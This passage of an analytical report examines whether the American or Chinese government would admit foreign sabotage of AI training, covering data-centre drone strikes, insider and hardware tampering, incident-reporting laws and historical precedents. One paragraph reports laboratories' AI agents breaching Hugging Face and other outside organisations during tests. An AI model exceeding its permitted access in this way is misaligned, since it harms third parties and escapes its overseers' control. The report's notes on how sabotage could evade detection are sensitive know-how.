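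The consultants also heard about a real attack on a particular component at a top American company's AI data centre, which would have shut the whole site for months if it had succeeded. Perrigo does not identify the company, the component, the date or the attacker, and the account relies on what officials and data-centre operators told the consultants. If the account is accurate, people in the industry knew about an attempt to sabotage American AI that the public learned of only through an anonymous anecdote. However, because the attack failed, the company had no long shutdown to explain.

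A successful attack would be more conspicuous. A fire draws witnesses, and damage to outside power lines affects the neighbours. When drones hit the area around Yandex's Vladimir site, they knocked out two substations that supplied 5,000 residents. But smoke from a burning transformer looks the same whether the transformer failed or someone tampered with it. A government could pass off sabotage of power or cooling equipment as an accident more easily than sabotage of most other targets, because the public already expects such equipment to fail.

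### Insiders and tampered hardware

An insider can sabotage a long training project without breaking in. Staff constantly change the project's code and data, so a harmful change may look like a routine edit. Even if investigators identify who made it, they still have to decide whether that person was malicious, careless or working for a foreign government.

Tampered chips would probably look unreliable at first. Meta has a good tool for finding faulty machines. When its engineers deliberately caused about 1,500 failures across dozens of jobs, the tool identified the right server in 97.8% of cases. But those failures made jobs hang, which is easier to trace than a chip that produces wrong results without any visible failure, and the tool doesn't identify why a machine failed. To find silent errors, Meta runs the same calculation on many servers and looks for one with a different result. This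 check would miss the sabotage if every chip had been altered in the same way, because all the servers would return the same wrong answer.

Commercial pressure also discourages thorough investigation. Wan and colleagues say that ByteDance's system prioritizes isolating suspect machines quickly over finding the exact cause, because thousands of costly GPUs may sit idle during a search. To avoid that delay, it may remove a few healthy machines. It would also remove a sabotaged machine before anyone had asked whether someone had tampered with it.

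Outsiders would probably learn of such an attack from an arrest, a court case or a leak. If prosecutors charged an insider with damaging AI work on a foreign state's behalf, the charge itself would be an admission, so outsiders might learn of the attack at the same time as the government admitted it.

### Strikes and explosions

Engineers would not mistake a drone strike for an equipment failure, so the 2026 attacks on data centres are evidence of what owners and governments say when they can hardly deny that something happened. But these were wartime attacks, and none took place on American or Chinese soil.

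Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, was cautious at first. In a notice quoted by 404 Media, it reported that "objects" had struck a data centre in the United Arab Emirates at about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time on 1 March, causing sparks and fire. Iranian missiles and drones were hitting targets around Dubai at the time. AWS would neither confirm nor deny a connection, according to *Amazon’s cloud unit reports fire after objects hit UAE data center* (Dey and Rajan, 2026). It named drone strikes as the cause at 4:19 p.m. on 2 March, almost 36 hours after the impact, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*.

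Once AWS had named the cause, it was fairly candid about the damage. It said the buildings and power supply had been damaged, and that water used to fight the fires had caused further damage (Fortune, 2026). It also warned customers that recovery would take a long time. But it did not announce until mid-September that some customer data could not be recovered (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

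Another strike in Bahrain on 1 April showed how a government can admit an attack and still conceal the victim. Bahrain's interior ministry said that crews were putting out a fire at "a facility of a company" after "Iranian aggression", according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*. The ministry did not name the company, and Amazon declined to discuss any specific strike. The Financial Times identified the owner as Amazon, citing an unnamed source, according to Pattanaik's *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guards said publicly that they were targeting data centres that supported enemy military and intelligence operations, according to News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026).

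Yandex disclosed the attack on its data center faster than Amazon had in March. Its services near Sasovo began to fail at 1:31 a.m. on 8 October. Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* reports that the company at first acknowledged only an "incident" and power problems, although groups that analyse public videos and images had already identified the building. Yandex confirmed a drone attack later that day. Cyprus Mail's *Russia’s Yandex says unclear whether data centre can be restored* (2026) reports that the company could not say whether the equipment was repairable and did not say whether the attack had damaged the two AI supercomputers inside. After drones hit its Kaluga site on 9 October, Yandex said that several modules there were completely disabled.

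Russian officials said less about the target. Regional authorities described the Sasovo damage as a fire at an industrial facility, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers*. After the Vladimir attack on 11 October, the region's governor confirmed that drones had hit "infrastructure" outside the city, Help Net Security's *Ukrainian drones hit Yandex data centers* (2026) reports. By 13 October the Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, was discussing the attack openly. In CNA's *Kremlin says the government is discussing Yandex's problems after Ukrainian strikes*, he concedes that Yandex has difficulties, then calls it "strong and powerful".

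Peskov's remarks would probably not count as an admission under the forecast's rule, because he acknowledged an attack on a company but did not say that Russia's AI development had suffered. Bahrain's statement would fail for a similar reason. A government that cannot hide a strike can still avoid saying what the strike destroyed, and it might do the same in peacetime.

Outsiders were also slow to establish how much Russian AI had lost. UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers* repeats an estimate by the outlet T-Invariant that the attacks may have disabled all three machines, but Yandex gave no details of their condition. According to UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers caused disruptions in Russia*, the cyber policy researcher Oleg Shakirov thought the scale of the damage was unknown but might be serious, because two sites were still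 offline.

The attackers also gave some information. President Zelensky did not explicitly claim the strikes, but Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days* quotes him as saying that Ukraine was "responding" to attacks on its own data centres and could not share all the details. A state that sabotaged an AI project in peacetime would have more reason to stay quiet, because it could not present the attack as part of an open war.

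Wartime also made the cause easier to guess. People in Dubai and Ryazan already knew that drones were flying, so they could explain the fires without laboratory tests. An isolated explosion at a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia would be harder to explain, and a government could plausibly call it an accident while investigators examined the debris.

### What outsiders can watch

Data centres are easy to find. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told EnterpriseAM that they are sprawling industrial buildings that appear on Google Maps. After the October strikes, Yandex removed its data centres in four Russian regions from its own mapping service, according to Free Press Journal's *Drones Strike Third Yandex Data Centre, Disrupts 80+ Services Across Russia*. It could not remove them from satellite images. Analysts use such images, permits and company statements to estimate a site's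 computing power. They can see a burnt roof or a halted building project, but they cannot tell whether the processors inside are training a new model, answering customers' questions or repeating six weeks of ruined work.

Outage data arrives sooner, but it measures disruption to customers rather than damage to AI research. In the first hours after the Sasovo strike, public outage monitors showed no widespread failure of Yandex's main consumer services, although the site housing two of its supercomputers was on fire. The monitoring service Detector404 later counted 58,268 complaints within 24 hours.

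After the strikes, observers also misread charts that showed a steep fall in automated traffic from Yandex's network. The charts spread online, and many people concluded that the drones had silenced Russian troll farms. Ilya Lozovsky, an editor at the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, explained that the charts measured things like search-engine requests. If a public attack can cause that much confusion, analysts are unlikely to infer a secret one from traffic data.

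Chip purchases are similarly ambiguous. A developer that has lost thousands of processors must replace them, so a sudden large order could be a clue. But AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives an example in which Washington sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that it is surging ahead, when China is only preparing a national cloud service. Outsiders could likewise mistake a replacement order for expansion.

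That essay is mainly a critique of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which requires each state to know when its rival is getting dangerously close to superintelligence. It identifies four difficulties:

1. Computing power, chips and data centres are poor measures of progress, because a better algorithm can matter as much as a bigger building.
2. A breakthrough may come too quickly for spies to report it and leaders to react.
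3. Many laboratories, some with several sites, share the work.
4. The spying needed to watch a rival can itself provoke a confrontation, partly because it also helps a state to steal secrets.

A state that misjudges its rival may attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. The essay's main example is R1, a model that DeepSeek released in January 2025. Senior American officials said it had surprised them, which the essay presents as a sign that the intelligence agencies may have missed it too. Their surprise is suggestive but not conclusive, since officials sometimes overlook the warnings they receive. According to the essay, better indicators could repair the scheme.

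The critique applies to setbacks as well as advances. To notice that sabotage has delayed a laboratory, an outsider must know roughly when it would otherwise have finished. Outsiders see release dates and benchmark scores, the results of standard tests, only when the work is done. A fire is easier to spot than a new algorithm, but a six-week delay may be harder to spot than either.

### American and Chinese laboratories

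The delay of DeepSeek's R2 model shows that a Chinese setback can still become known abroad. Early in 2025 Reuters reported that the company hoped to release R2, the successor to R1, by May, but it did not appear. In June The Information reported that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was unhappy with its performance. In August the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, gave another reason: DeepSeek had been unable to train the model on Huawei's Ascend chips, which Chinese authorities had encouraged it to use, and had returned to Nvidia's chips for training.

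Foreign reporters found out about DeepSeek's delay within weeks and offered a technical cause within about three months. Neither account attributed the delay to sabotage. But a covert attack might also look like persistent trouble with unfamiliar chips to DeepSeek's own staff, and a journalist who interviewed them would then report a technical problem. The case is better evidence that outsiders can discover a Chinese delay than that they can discover its cause. It also doesn't show how often they discover delays, because nobody can count the ones that never leaked.

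AI Frontiers argues that China can watch its rival more easily than the United States can. American laboratories have weak security, and China's closed political system gives its counterintelligence services more freedom to monitor people. Chinese firms also have close ties to the government and must assist it on request. This argument is about spies, but much of it applies to journalists. A former OpenAI researcher told Gladstone's consultants about two security weaknesses at the company. Colleagues had reported one of them internally, but it went unaddressed for months. OpenAI replied that the claims appeared outdated. A Chinese engineer who talked to foreigners about an attack that Beijing wanted to hide would run a much greater risk than the OpenAI researcher did.

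China is more open in some respects. Its leading firms increasingly publish their model weights, so foreigners can examine the finished models in more detail than most leading American ones. ByteDance has also described its training failures about as thoroughly as Meta has. But firms choose when to publish such records and publish only totals, so a reader could not pick out one act of sabotage. Officials in either country may learn of an attack through legally required incident reports, but the public would not learn of it from a confidential report.

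Whether the target is American or Chinese probably matters little for a missile strike, which foreign satellites would photograph, or for poisoned data, which outsiders would probably miss. It matters more for a wrecked cluster or a disabled cooling plant. An American developer's staff, suppliers and insurers could tell a large domestic press, while Chinese censors could suppress the story at home and leave it to foreign reporters. For the same damage, Washington should therefore expect a higher *p* than Beijing, which gives it more reason to disclose the sabotage before somebody else does.

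## Reading the American record

If a foreign state damaged an American AI project, the White House would need help from people it does not control to keep the attack secret. A private company would own the damaged machines, several agencies would share the intelligence, and Congress could ask to see it. American law also requires some companies to report such incidents, though mostly to officials who do not have to publish what they learn.

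### Who could reveal an attack

The developer would usually be the first to know that something had gone wrong, and its suppliers, customers and insurers might find out soon afterwards. *Data Center Security* (2026), a guide for data-centre owners by the law firm WilmerHale, advises them to write incident notification into their purchasing contracts and to decide in advance who will notify customers and the government.

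The guide also tells owners to check whether their insurance excludes war and state-backed cyber operations, and what proof of attribution those exclusions require. A developer with such a policy could lose its payout if Washington announced that a foreign state had done the damage, so it might prefer an official account that names no culprit, though its insurer would want the state named. After the Russian malware NotPetya spread around the world in 2017, insurers cited war exclusions when they refused to pay the drug company Merck, but New Jersey's courts sided with Merck.

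Intelligence agencies may be the first to know who carried out an act of sabotage, because they can read foreign communications that a company never sees. But the company and the agencies do not necessarily share what they know. For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research ranked the most important tasks in AI security. They put a national strategy to deter state theft or sabotage of AI assets first, and trusted systems for sharing incident reports and threat intelligence second. The paper discloses that several of its contributors work for a company that sells security services to AI laboratories, so they have an interest in such findings. If the sharing really is poor, a developer could have evidence of the damage and an agency evidence of intent, and neither could give a full account alone.

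The president can declassify the intelligence and announce the attack at any time, or raise it privately with Beijing through the incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September 2026. He has less control over what members of Congress disclose. Federal law requires the executive branch to keep the congressional intelligence committees informed of intelligence activities, so their members would probably hear of a serious case. The Constitution also protects members from prosecution for what they say in debate. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used that protection to read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record.

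Congress will have more reason to investigate from January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers under a Republican president. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats and outside groups have signalled that they will examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. A new cross-party House caucus also plans to assess why AI systems malfunction or are compromised, using its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence community. A committee chairman who discovered that the White House had hidden an attack would gain politically by exposing it, so divided government should raise *p*, the chance of exposure.

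The press has strong legal protection. In the Pentagon Papers case, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the documents, and since then the government has mostly had to ask editors to hold a story. Journalists' sources take more risk. An official who leaks classified intelligence can go to prison, whereas an engineer who describes a ruined training run mainly risks dismissal and a lawsuit. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, the state's AI law protects employees of frontier developers who report certain risks or violations. The law covers reports to officials and managers, but not tips to journalists.

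### The one report that reaches the public

The table lists the main federal and state reporting rules as of early December 2026. Only the securities rule makes descriptions of individual incidents public.

| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline | Would sabotage trigger it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Securities disclosure | The public | Four business days after the company decides the incident is material | Yes, if the attack was a cyberattack and the loss matters to investors |
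| California's AI law | State officials | 15 days | Rarely |
| New York's AI law, from January 2027 | State officials | 72 hours | Probably rarely |
| Federal critical-infrastructure rule, not yet in force | The cyber defence agency CISA | 72 hours | Yes, for a serious cyberattack on a covered company |
| Defence contractors' rule | The Department of War | 72 hours | Yes, for a cyberattack on systems used in defence work |

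The securities rule is Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form on which companies report important events to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The rule, as quoted in Department of Justice (2023) guidelines on delayed disclosure, requires a company to describe the nature, scope and timing of a material cybersecurity incident and its likely impact on the business. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company may leave out technical details that would impede its response.

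The SEC defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorised event on or through a company's information systems that jeopardises those systems or the information in them. If an intruder erased model weights or altered the software controlling a cooling pump, that would meet the definition. A drone strike that destroyed a building would not, although a listed company could hardly avoid telling investors about it.

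Materiality depends on the size of the victim. Losing six weeks of training might matter a great deal to the shareholders of a company that sells little except AI. Alphabet, Google's parent, could decide that the same loss was immaterial given its advertising business. A developer therefore has some room to stay quiet, although the SEC requires it to decide on materiality without unreasonable delay.

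The rule now covers more of the industry than it did a year ago. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November, and that SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, raised $75 billion in June. A laboratory with no registered securities does not have to make such a filing to investors, though a listed company that rents computers to it might have to.

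A filing under Item 1.05 would not settle the forecast, because it would be a company disclosure. The company need not name the attacker or say that a state was involved. But once a developer has publicly disclosed that an intruder halted its training run, the government can no longer keep the attack itself secret and has much less reason to stay silent.

### How the government can delay a filing

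The Attorney General can delay a filing by telling the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The Department of Justice bases this decision on the danger of disclosing the attack rather than the danger of the attack itself. It expects few cases to qualify, because a company can usually describe an incident in general enough terms to avoid that risk.

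Several of the listed grounds would fit sabotage by a foreign state. Disclosure might reveal a confidential source, a risk that is higher under the guidelines when the company learned of the incident only because an agency warned it. Disclosure might also spoil an operation against the attacker, interfere with repairs to a critical system, or draw attention to a software flaw that has no fix yet. The Attorney General can let a company disclose only part of what happened, such as the date of an attack but not its nature.

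The first delay lasts up to 30 days, the second up to 30 more, and a final one, for extraordinary national-security cases, up to 60. After 120 days, the SEC must approve any further delay. According to an SEC staff answer reproduced by PwC, a company must still file within four business days if its request for a delay goes unanswered. The guidelines also don't let an agency impose silence on a company, because an agency that wants a delay is supposed to get the company's agreement before it asks the Attorney General.

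In the invented case of the altered cooling pumps, the FBI reached its conclusion on 10 April 2027. Suppose the developer is a listed company and decides on Monday 12 April that the loss is material. Its filing is due on Friday 16 April. If the Attorney General grants every delay in full, the deadline moves to 16 May, then 15 June, then 14 August. That would still leave almost eight months of the forecast's 12-month window.

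On 19 April 2024, AT&T learned that hackers claimed to have copied its customers' call records, and it later found that they had taken records covering nearly all its mobile customers. The Justice Department approved delays in disclosure on 9 May and 5 June, and AT&T told the public on 12 July, 84 days after it first heard of the theft. Although this was data theft rather than sabotage, the provision that allowed the delays would also apply to a cyberattack on a training run.

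### State rules and unfinished federal ones

California's incident rule for AI developers took effect in January 2026. According to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The office may pass reports to the governor, the Legislature or the federal government, but the public has no right to see them. From January 2027, the office must produce an annual report with anonymous, combined information, leaving out anything that would compromise national security or a developer's trade secrets. Readers of that report might learn that an incident had occurred in the industry, but probably not which company it had affected.

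Most sabotage would never enter the system, because the law was written with harm from models to people in mind and defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Unauthorised access to model weights, or their modification or theft, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The other categories are harm from a catastrophic risk created by a model, loss of control over a model that results in someone being hurt, and a model that deceives its own developer in a dangerous way. A foreign service could erase a half-trained model, or shut down the cooling in the data centre, without causing an incident in any of these categories.

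New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident to state officials. Legislators amended it in 2026 to follow California's wording closely, so it probably has the same gap. Illinois also has incident rules for AI developers. They would change the forecast only if they made reports public or covered damage that injures nobody, the two points where California's law falls short.

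Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law as of 2 December, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers to report AI incidents and undergo independent audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and its original version would have barred states from adding reporting duties, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In November Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, published an outline that would let stronger state laws stand, but she had not released the full text. Any bill would also need a Republican president's signature or enough votes to override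 his veto.

A broader federal duty is closer to taking effect. Under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, companies in critical sectors will have to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that the final rule was still under White House review on 11 November, and National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) expects it to take effect in early 2027. The proposed definition of an incident covers attacks on the integrity or availability of an information system, so it fits sabotage much better than California's. But Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* cautions that CISA may still change which companies the rule covers. The act also exempts the reports from public-records requests.

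Three-day reporting could raise or lower the forecast. An agency that receives reports within three days is more likely to discover that an attack was deliberate, which starts the 12-month window sooner. It would also have a confidential file on the attack and would then have to decide whether to admit the sabotage.

### The balloon that stopped Hanford

The closest American precedent dates from 1945. Between November 1944 and April 1945, Japan released more than 9,000 hydrogen balloons to carry bombs across the Pacific on high winds. A few American newspapers and magazines reported the first landings. On 4 January 1945, the Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters to report nothing more, so that Japan could not learn whether its balloons were arriving. Nearly all of them complied, although the wartime code behind the request was voluntary.

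On 10 March a balloon struck a power line serving Washington State's Hanford works, which was making plutonium for the atomic bomb. The power failed only briefly, but safety systems shut the plant down. Colonel Franklin Matthias, the officer in charge, later recalled that it took about three days to return to full capacity. Japan had not aimed at Hanford and did not know what it was. But an enemy weapon had interrupted the country's most important secret project, and the public heard nothing about it during the war.

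Deaths eventually forced the government to acknowledge the balloons. On 5 May a balloon bomb killed a pregnant woman and five children on an outing near Bly, Oregon, and the first local reports gave no cause for the explosion. On 22 May the War and Navy Departments confirmed that Japanese balloons had been landing and warned people not to touch them, but did not mention Hanford. Under the forecast's rule that statement would count as a no, because the government admitted the attacks but not their effect on the project. By then Japan had stopped launching balloons, partly because it had seen little evidence that they worked.

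The secrecy depended on conditions that a modern president would not have. The country was fighting a total war, editors accepted censorship, and most of Hanford's workers did not know what they were making. The case is better evidence of what a government would try to hide than of what it could hide now. It also suggests that officials will warn the public about a danger to life but keep quiet about damage to a strategic project, which needs no public warning.

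### Who spoke first about Chinese intrusions

Modern American administrations have been fairly open about Chinese hacking, but they have held back different facts each time. In April 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps the records of federal employees, found that intruders had copied its files. About seven weeks later, on 4 June, it announced the loss of about four million people's records. On 9 July it added that the intruders had taken background-check files on 21.5 million people. James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, called China the leading suspect in June, but the Obama administration decided not to accuse China formally and never officially attributed the breach. As in Singapore, the government had people to warn, which would not be the case after a failed training run.

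The American government disclosed the Volt Typhoon case voluntarily. On 24 May 2023 Microsoft, the American cyber agencies and four allied governments announced that a Chinese state group had broken into critical infrastructure in Guam and elsewhere in the United States. Microsoft said the group had been active since mid-2021. In February 2024 the agencies said the group was positioning itself to disrupt communications, energy, transport and water in a crisis, and had been inside some networks for at least five years.

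They named the attacker and the sectors but not the victims. One victim was the electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, which the FBI had alerted in November 2023. The public learned its name in March 2025 from the utility and the security company Dragos. After an attack on an AI developer, officials might similarly announce only that China had disrupted "critical infrastructure". That would be candid by the standards of most governments, but it would not count as an admission of AI sabotage.

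The Wall Street Journal reported in late September 2024 on Salt Typhoon, a Chinese espionage campaign against American telephone companies. The FBI and CISA confirmed on 25 October that they were investigating Chinese access to telecommunications networks, and on 13 November they described a broad espionage campaign. In December a White House official, Anne Neuberger, said that the hackers had breached at least eight American companies, and she later raised the count to nine. The government's first admission came quickly, about a month after the press report.

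In all three cases the intruders copied information or waited, and officials could say they had caught them. Admitting that a rival had crippled a leading AI project would be more embarrassing. An inference from these cases to AI sabotage therefore probably overstates how willing Washington would be to speak.

### Two destructive attacks on companies

The North Korean and Iranian attacks that each damaged an American company in 2014 are closer to sabotage. On 24 November 2014, hackers disabled thousands of computers at Sony Pictures, which was about to release a comedy about killing North Korea's leader. They left threatening messages on employees' screens and published stolen emails. The FBI publicly blamed North Korea on 19 December, 25 days later. The hackers had already made the attack public, so the government had little to hide except its evidence.

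The other victim was the casino company Las Vegas Sands, whose owner had suggested a nuclear strike on the Iranian desert as a warning. On 10 February 2014 hackers wiped computers across its American network. The company acknowledged a hack but not how destructive it had been. Bloomberg Businessweek revealed the extent of the damage that December, and Clapper publicly blamed Iran on 26 February 2015, 12 months and 16 days after the attack. Whether his statement would have fallen inside the forecast's window depends on when officials concluded that Iran was responsible, which could have been weeks after the hack.

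Two cases are too few to establish a base rate, but the difference between them fits the decision rule. U.S. officials spoke within a month when the attackers had publicized the attack, but waited until the press had reported it when the company had kept most of the damage private.

### What AI companies do with bad news

OpenAI kept a breach from the public for more than a year. Early in 2023 a hacker got into its internal messaging system and copied details from employees' discussions about the company's technology. Executives told the staff at a meeting in April 2023 and informed the board, but they did not tell the FBI, according to The New York Times, which first reported the breach on 4 July 2024. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer or partner information, and believed that he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

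The secret lasted about 15 months after the staff meeting, although hundreds of people could have leaked it. The breach was espionage at most, and the hacker did not reach the systems OpenAI uses to build its models. But the case shows that the government may not know about an attack that a laboratory's whole staff has discussed. If the executives had been wrong about the hacker, the FBI would have had no chance to correct them.

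In 2026 laboratories also had to explain several incidents caused by their own AI agents. Between 11 and 13 July a large group of OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to the technical report it published in August. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. Another incident caused by a laboratory's agents, at the Australian Medicare portal, also became public only after a delay.

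These events show how firms handle embarrassment, although none of them was sabotage, because no hostile state was behind them. The firms disclosed them within days or months, but for part of each delay the company did not yet know what its agents had done. There was also an outside victim who could speak first, as Hugging Face did. A sabotaged developer would itself be the victim, and if the attack hit only a training cluster, there might be no outside victim to disclose it. The delays of 2026 are therefore more likely to understate than overstate how long a developer could stay quiet about sabotage.

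### If frontier work became classified

At present the government can classify some of the facts about an attack but not others. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, covers only information that the government owns, controls or has had produced for it. An attack by a foreign service does not make a private laboratory's engineering logs classified, although the FBI's evidence about who did it can be. A laboratory employee could therefore lawfully know, and might repeat, that the pumps failed because someone had tampered with them, while the foreign service's name stayed secret.

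That would change if Washington moved frontier training into a government project or put it under classified defence contracts. Engineers and suppliers would need security clearances, and they could go to prison for describing a ruined training run. The developer would report cyberattacks to the Department of War. A separate SEC rule requires companies to leave classified information out of their filings, and it has no 120-day limit. The executive order forbids officials to classify information merely to prevent embarrassment, but after an act of sabotage they could almost always cite a real intelligence source or security weakness to protect.

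Classification would also change the inputs to the decision rule from the earlier section. It would lower *p*, because fewer people could talk. It may also lower *L*, the penalty for getting caught, because a president can say that the law required secrecy. In the first case of that section's table, cutting *L* from 4 to 2 would raise the threshold for admitting the attack from 0.6 to 0.75. An admission might also reveal that the project exists, which would increase *A* and raise the threshold further.

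The Pentagon took about 21 months to confirm a press report of a 2008 intrusion into classified networks. Military analysts had found a malicious program, agent.btz, on the networks that autumn, introduced by an infected flash drive. The Los Angeles Times reported the intrusion in November 2008. William Lynn, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, confirmed it in August 2010 in a Foreign Affairs article that blamed a foreign intelligence agency without naming the country. Officials waited much longer than they did after the Salt Typhoon story. The program was built for spying, and one case is limited evidence, but a classified act of sabotage could easily remain unconfirmed beyond a 12-month window.

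Secrecy on the scale of Hanford would still be hard to achieve. A modern developer sells its models to millions of people, who would notice if new ones stopped appearing. Its data centres are visible from space, and its power comes from utilities that also serve other customers. Classification could conceal why a setback happened much more easily than the fact that there had been one.

### How long each secret could last

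The estimates below are rough judgements from these laws and cases. They assume that the victim knows that the damage was deliberate.

| Attack on an American developer | Who could keep it secret | For how long |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poisoned data or a subtly degraded run | The developer, with or without an agency | Years |
| Cyberattack on a private developer's training cluster | The developer | A year or more |
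| Material cyberattack on a listed developer | The Attorney General, with the company's consent | About four months, or longer if the SEC agrees |
| Sabotage of power or cooling | The developer and the investigators, who could hide the cause but perhaps not the outage | Months |
| Sabotage by an insider | The developer and prosecutors | Until an arrest or a leak, which may take years |
| Drone or missile strike | Nobody | Hours |
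| Covert attack on a classified project | The executive branch and the intelligence committees | More than a year |

The White House controls few of these secrets by itself and depends on the developer to hide the damage. A developer with shareholders can do that for only a few months once it accepts that the loss is material. But intelligence agencies often hold the evidence that points to a foreign state, and they can keep it classified for years. A likely American outcome is therefore that a company reports an intruder interrupted its training, while the government declines to comment. That would count as a no unless Congress or a reporter pressed officials into confirming the attack within the 12 months.

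## Reading the Chinese record

A Chinese company that loses a training run must tell the government within hours, and the government controls what Chinese newspapers and social media platforms may publish about it. Beijing could therefore hide an attack from its own public more easily than Washington could. But Chinese agencies have announced several American break-ins at Chinese institutions, sometimes listing what the intruders took. Forecasting a Chinese admission therefore requires working out which attacks the government chooses to publicise.

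### How the news would reach Beijing

China's new rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents took effect on 1 November 2025. They apply to almost any business that runs a computer network, according to Zhong Lun's *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules*, a law firm's guide. The business must report an incident once it reaches the second-lowest of four levels of severity. According to Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025), a direct loss of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000) is enough to reach that level. Losses above 100 million yuan (about $14 million) put an incident in the highest category.

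Sabotage of a large training run could easily pass both thresholds. Suppose an attack ruins six weeks of work on 10,000 processors that cost $2 an hour each to rent. Six weeks is 1,008 hours, so the wasted computing is worth about $20 million. That would be in the highest category if regulators treated it as a direct loss.

The rules cover hardware failures and natural disasters as well as attacks, so the company would not need to know that anyone had attacked it for them to apply. They also cover damage that injures nobody, which California's AI law mostly does not. The deadlines below come from China Law Library's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, an English translation of the rules.

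| Who runs the damaged system | Who receives the first report | Deadline | When a serious case must reach the national cyberspace agency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An operator of critical information infrastructure | The responsible department and the police | 1 hour | Within another 30 minutes |
| A central government body or its affiliate | Its own cyberspace office | 2 hours | Within another hour |
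| Any other company | The provincial cyberspace office | 4 hours | Within another hour |

An AI developer might belong in the first row or the last. China's State Council's *关键信息基础设施安全保护条例* (2021), the regulations on critical information infrastructure, cover sectors such as communications, energy and finance, as well as other important systems whose destruction could seriously endanger national security or the public interest. A leading AI cluster could fit that last description. If the developer discovered the damage at 9 a.m., the national agency should know by 10:30 a.m. if the cluster counted as critical infrastructure, or by 2 p.m. if the developer counted as an ordinary company.

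The first report needs to cover only what happened, where and when, and how severe it was. The company can add its analysis of the cause and any clues about an attacker later, and it must submit a full review within 30 days of resolving the incident. Beijing would therefore probably hear about the damage well before it concluded that a foreign state was responsible. The forecast's 12 months begin when it reaches that conclusion. If engineers mistook poisoned data for a bad batch of training text, they might never report it.

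Companies face heavier penalties if they hide an incident with serious consequences, and may escape punishment if they took sensible precautions and reported promptly. A Chinese developer would break the law by keeping a serious breach from the authorities, as OpenAI kept its 2023 breach from the FBI. Some may do so anyway. The rules are only a year old, and little is known about how well companies obey them.

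The rules do not list the Ministry of State Security (MSS) as a recipient, but it can find out in other ways. Companies must report suspected crimes to the police immediately, and the national cyberspace agency passes serious cases to other departments. The Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, counts a foreign spy agency's cyberattack on critical infrastructure as espionage and requires organisations to report espionage. Incidents involving state secrets go through a separate channel.

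The ministry may already be close to the AI industry. Ekonomist's *Çin'in gizli çip operasyonu deşifre oldu*, a Turkish article from November 2026, relays a New York Times report that the MSS has spent at least two years secretly helping Chinese companies obtain advanced AI chips. The team doing this reportedly answers directly to the minister, Chen Yixin. The Times's sources were people in the industry. If they are right, the ministry already knows the companies and suppliers it would have to question after an attack.

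### What the secrecy law covers

China's revised secrecy law, the NPC Standing Committee's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), applies to companies and private citizens as well as officials. It lists science and technology, economic development and criminal investigations among the subjects that can contain state secrets. Information in these areas qualifies if its release could harm national security or interests. Unlike the American classification rules, these categories can cover information that the government neither owns nor controls, so Chinese officials could more easily treat a private laboratory's account of a wrecked training run as secret.

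The MSS could classify the case itself. According to the Chinese text in NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), police and state security organs set the secrecy level for matters within their own work. A top secret can stay secret for 30 years, and officials can extend that period. Staff with access to secrets need approval to travel abroad, and their travel and employment remain restricted for a period after they leave their posts. Officials share the detailed definitions of what is secret only with the people concerned. An engineer at a private laboratory might therefore have no safe way to find out whether a story about sabotaged pumps was a state secret.

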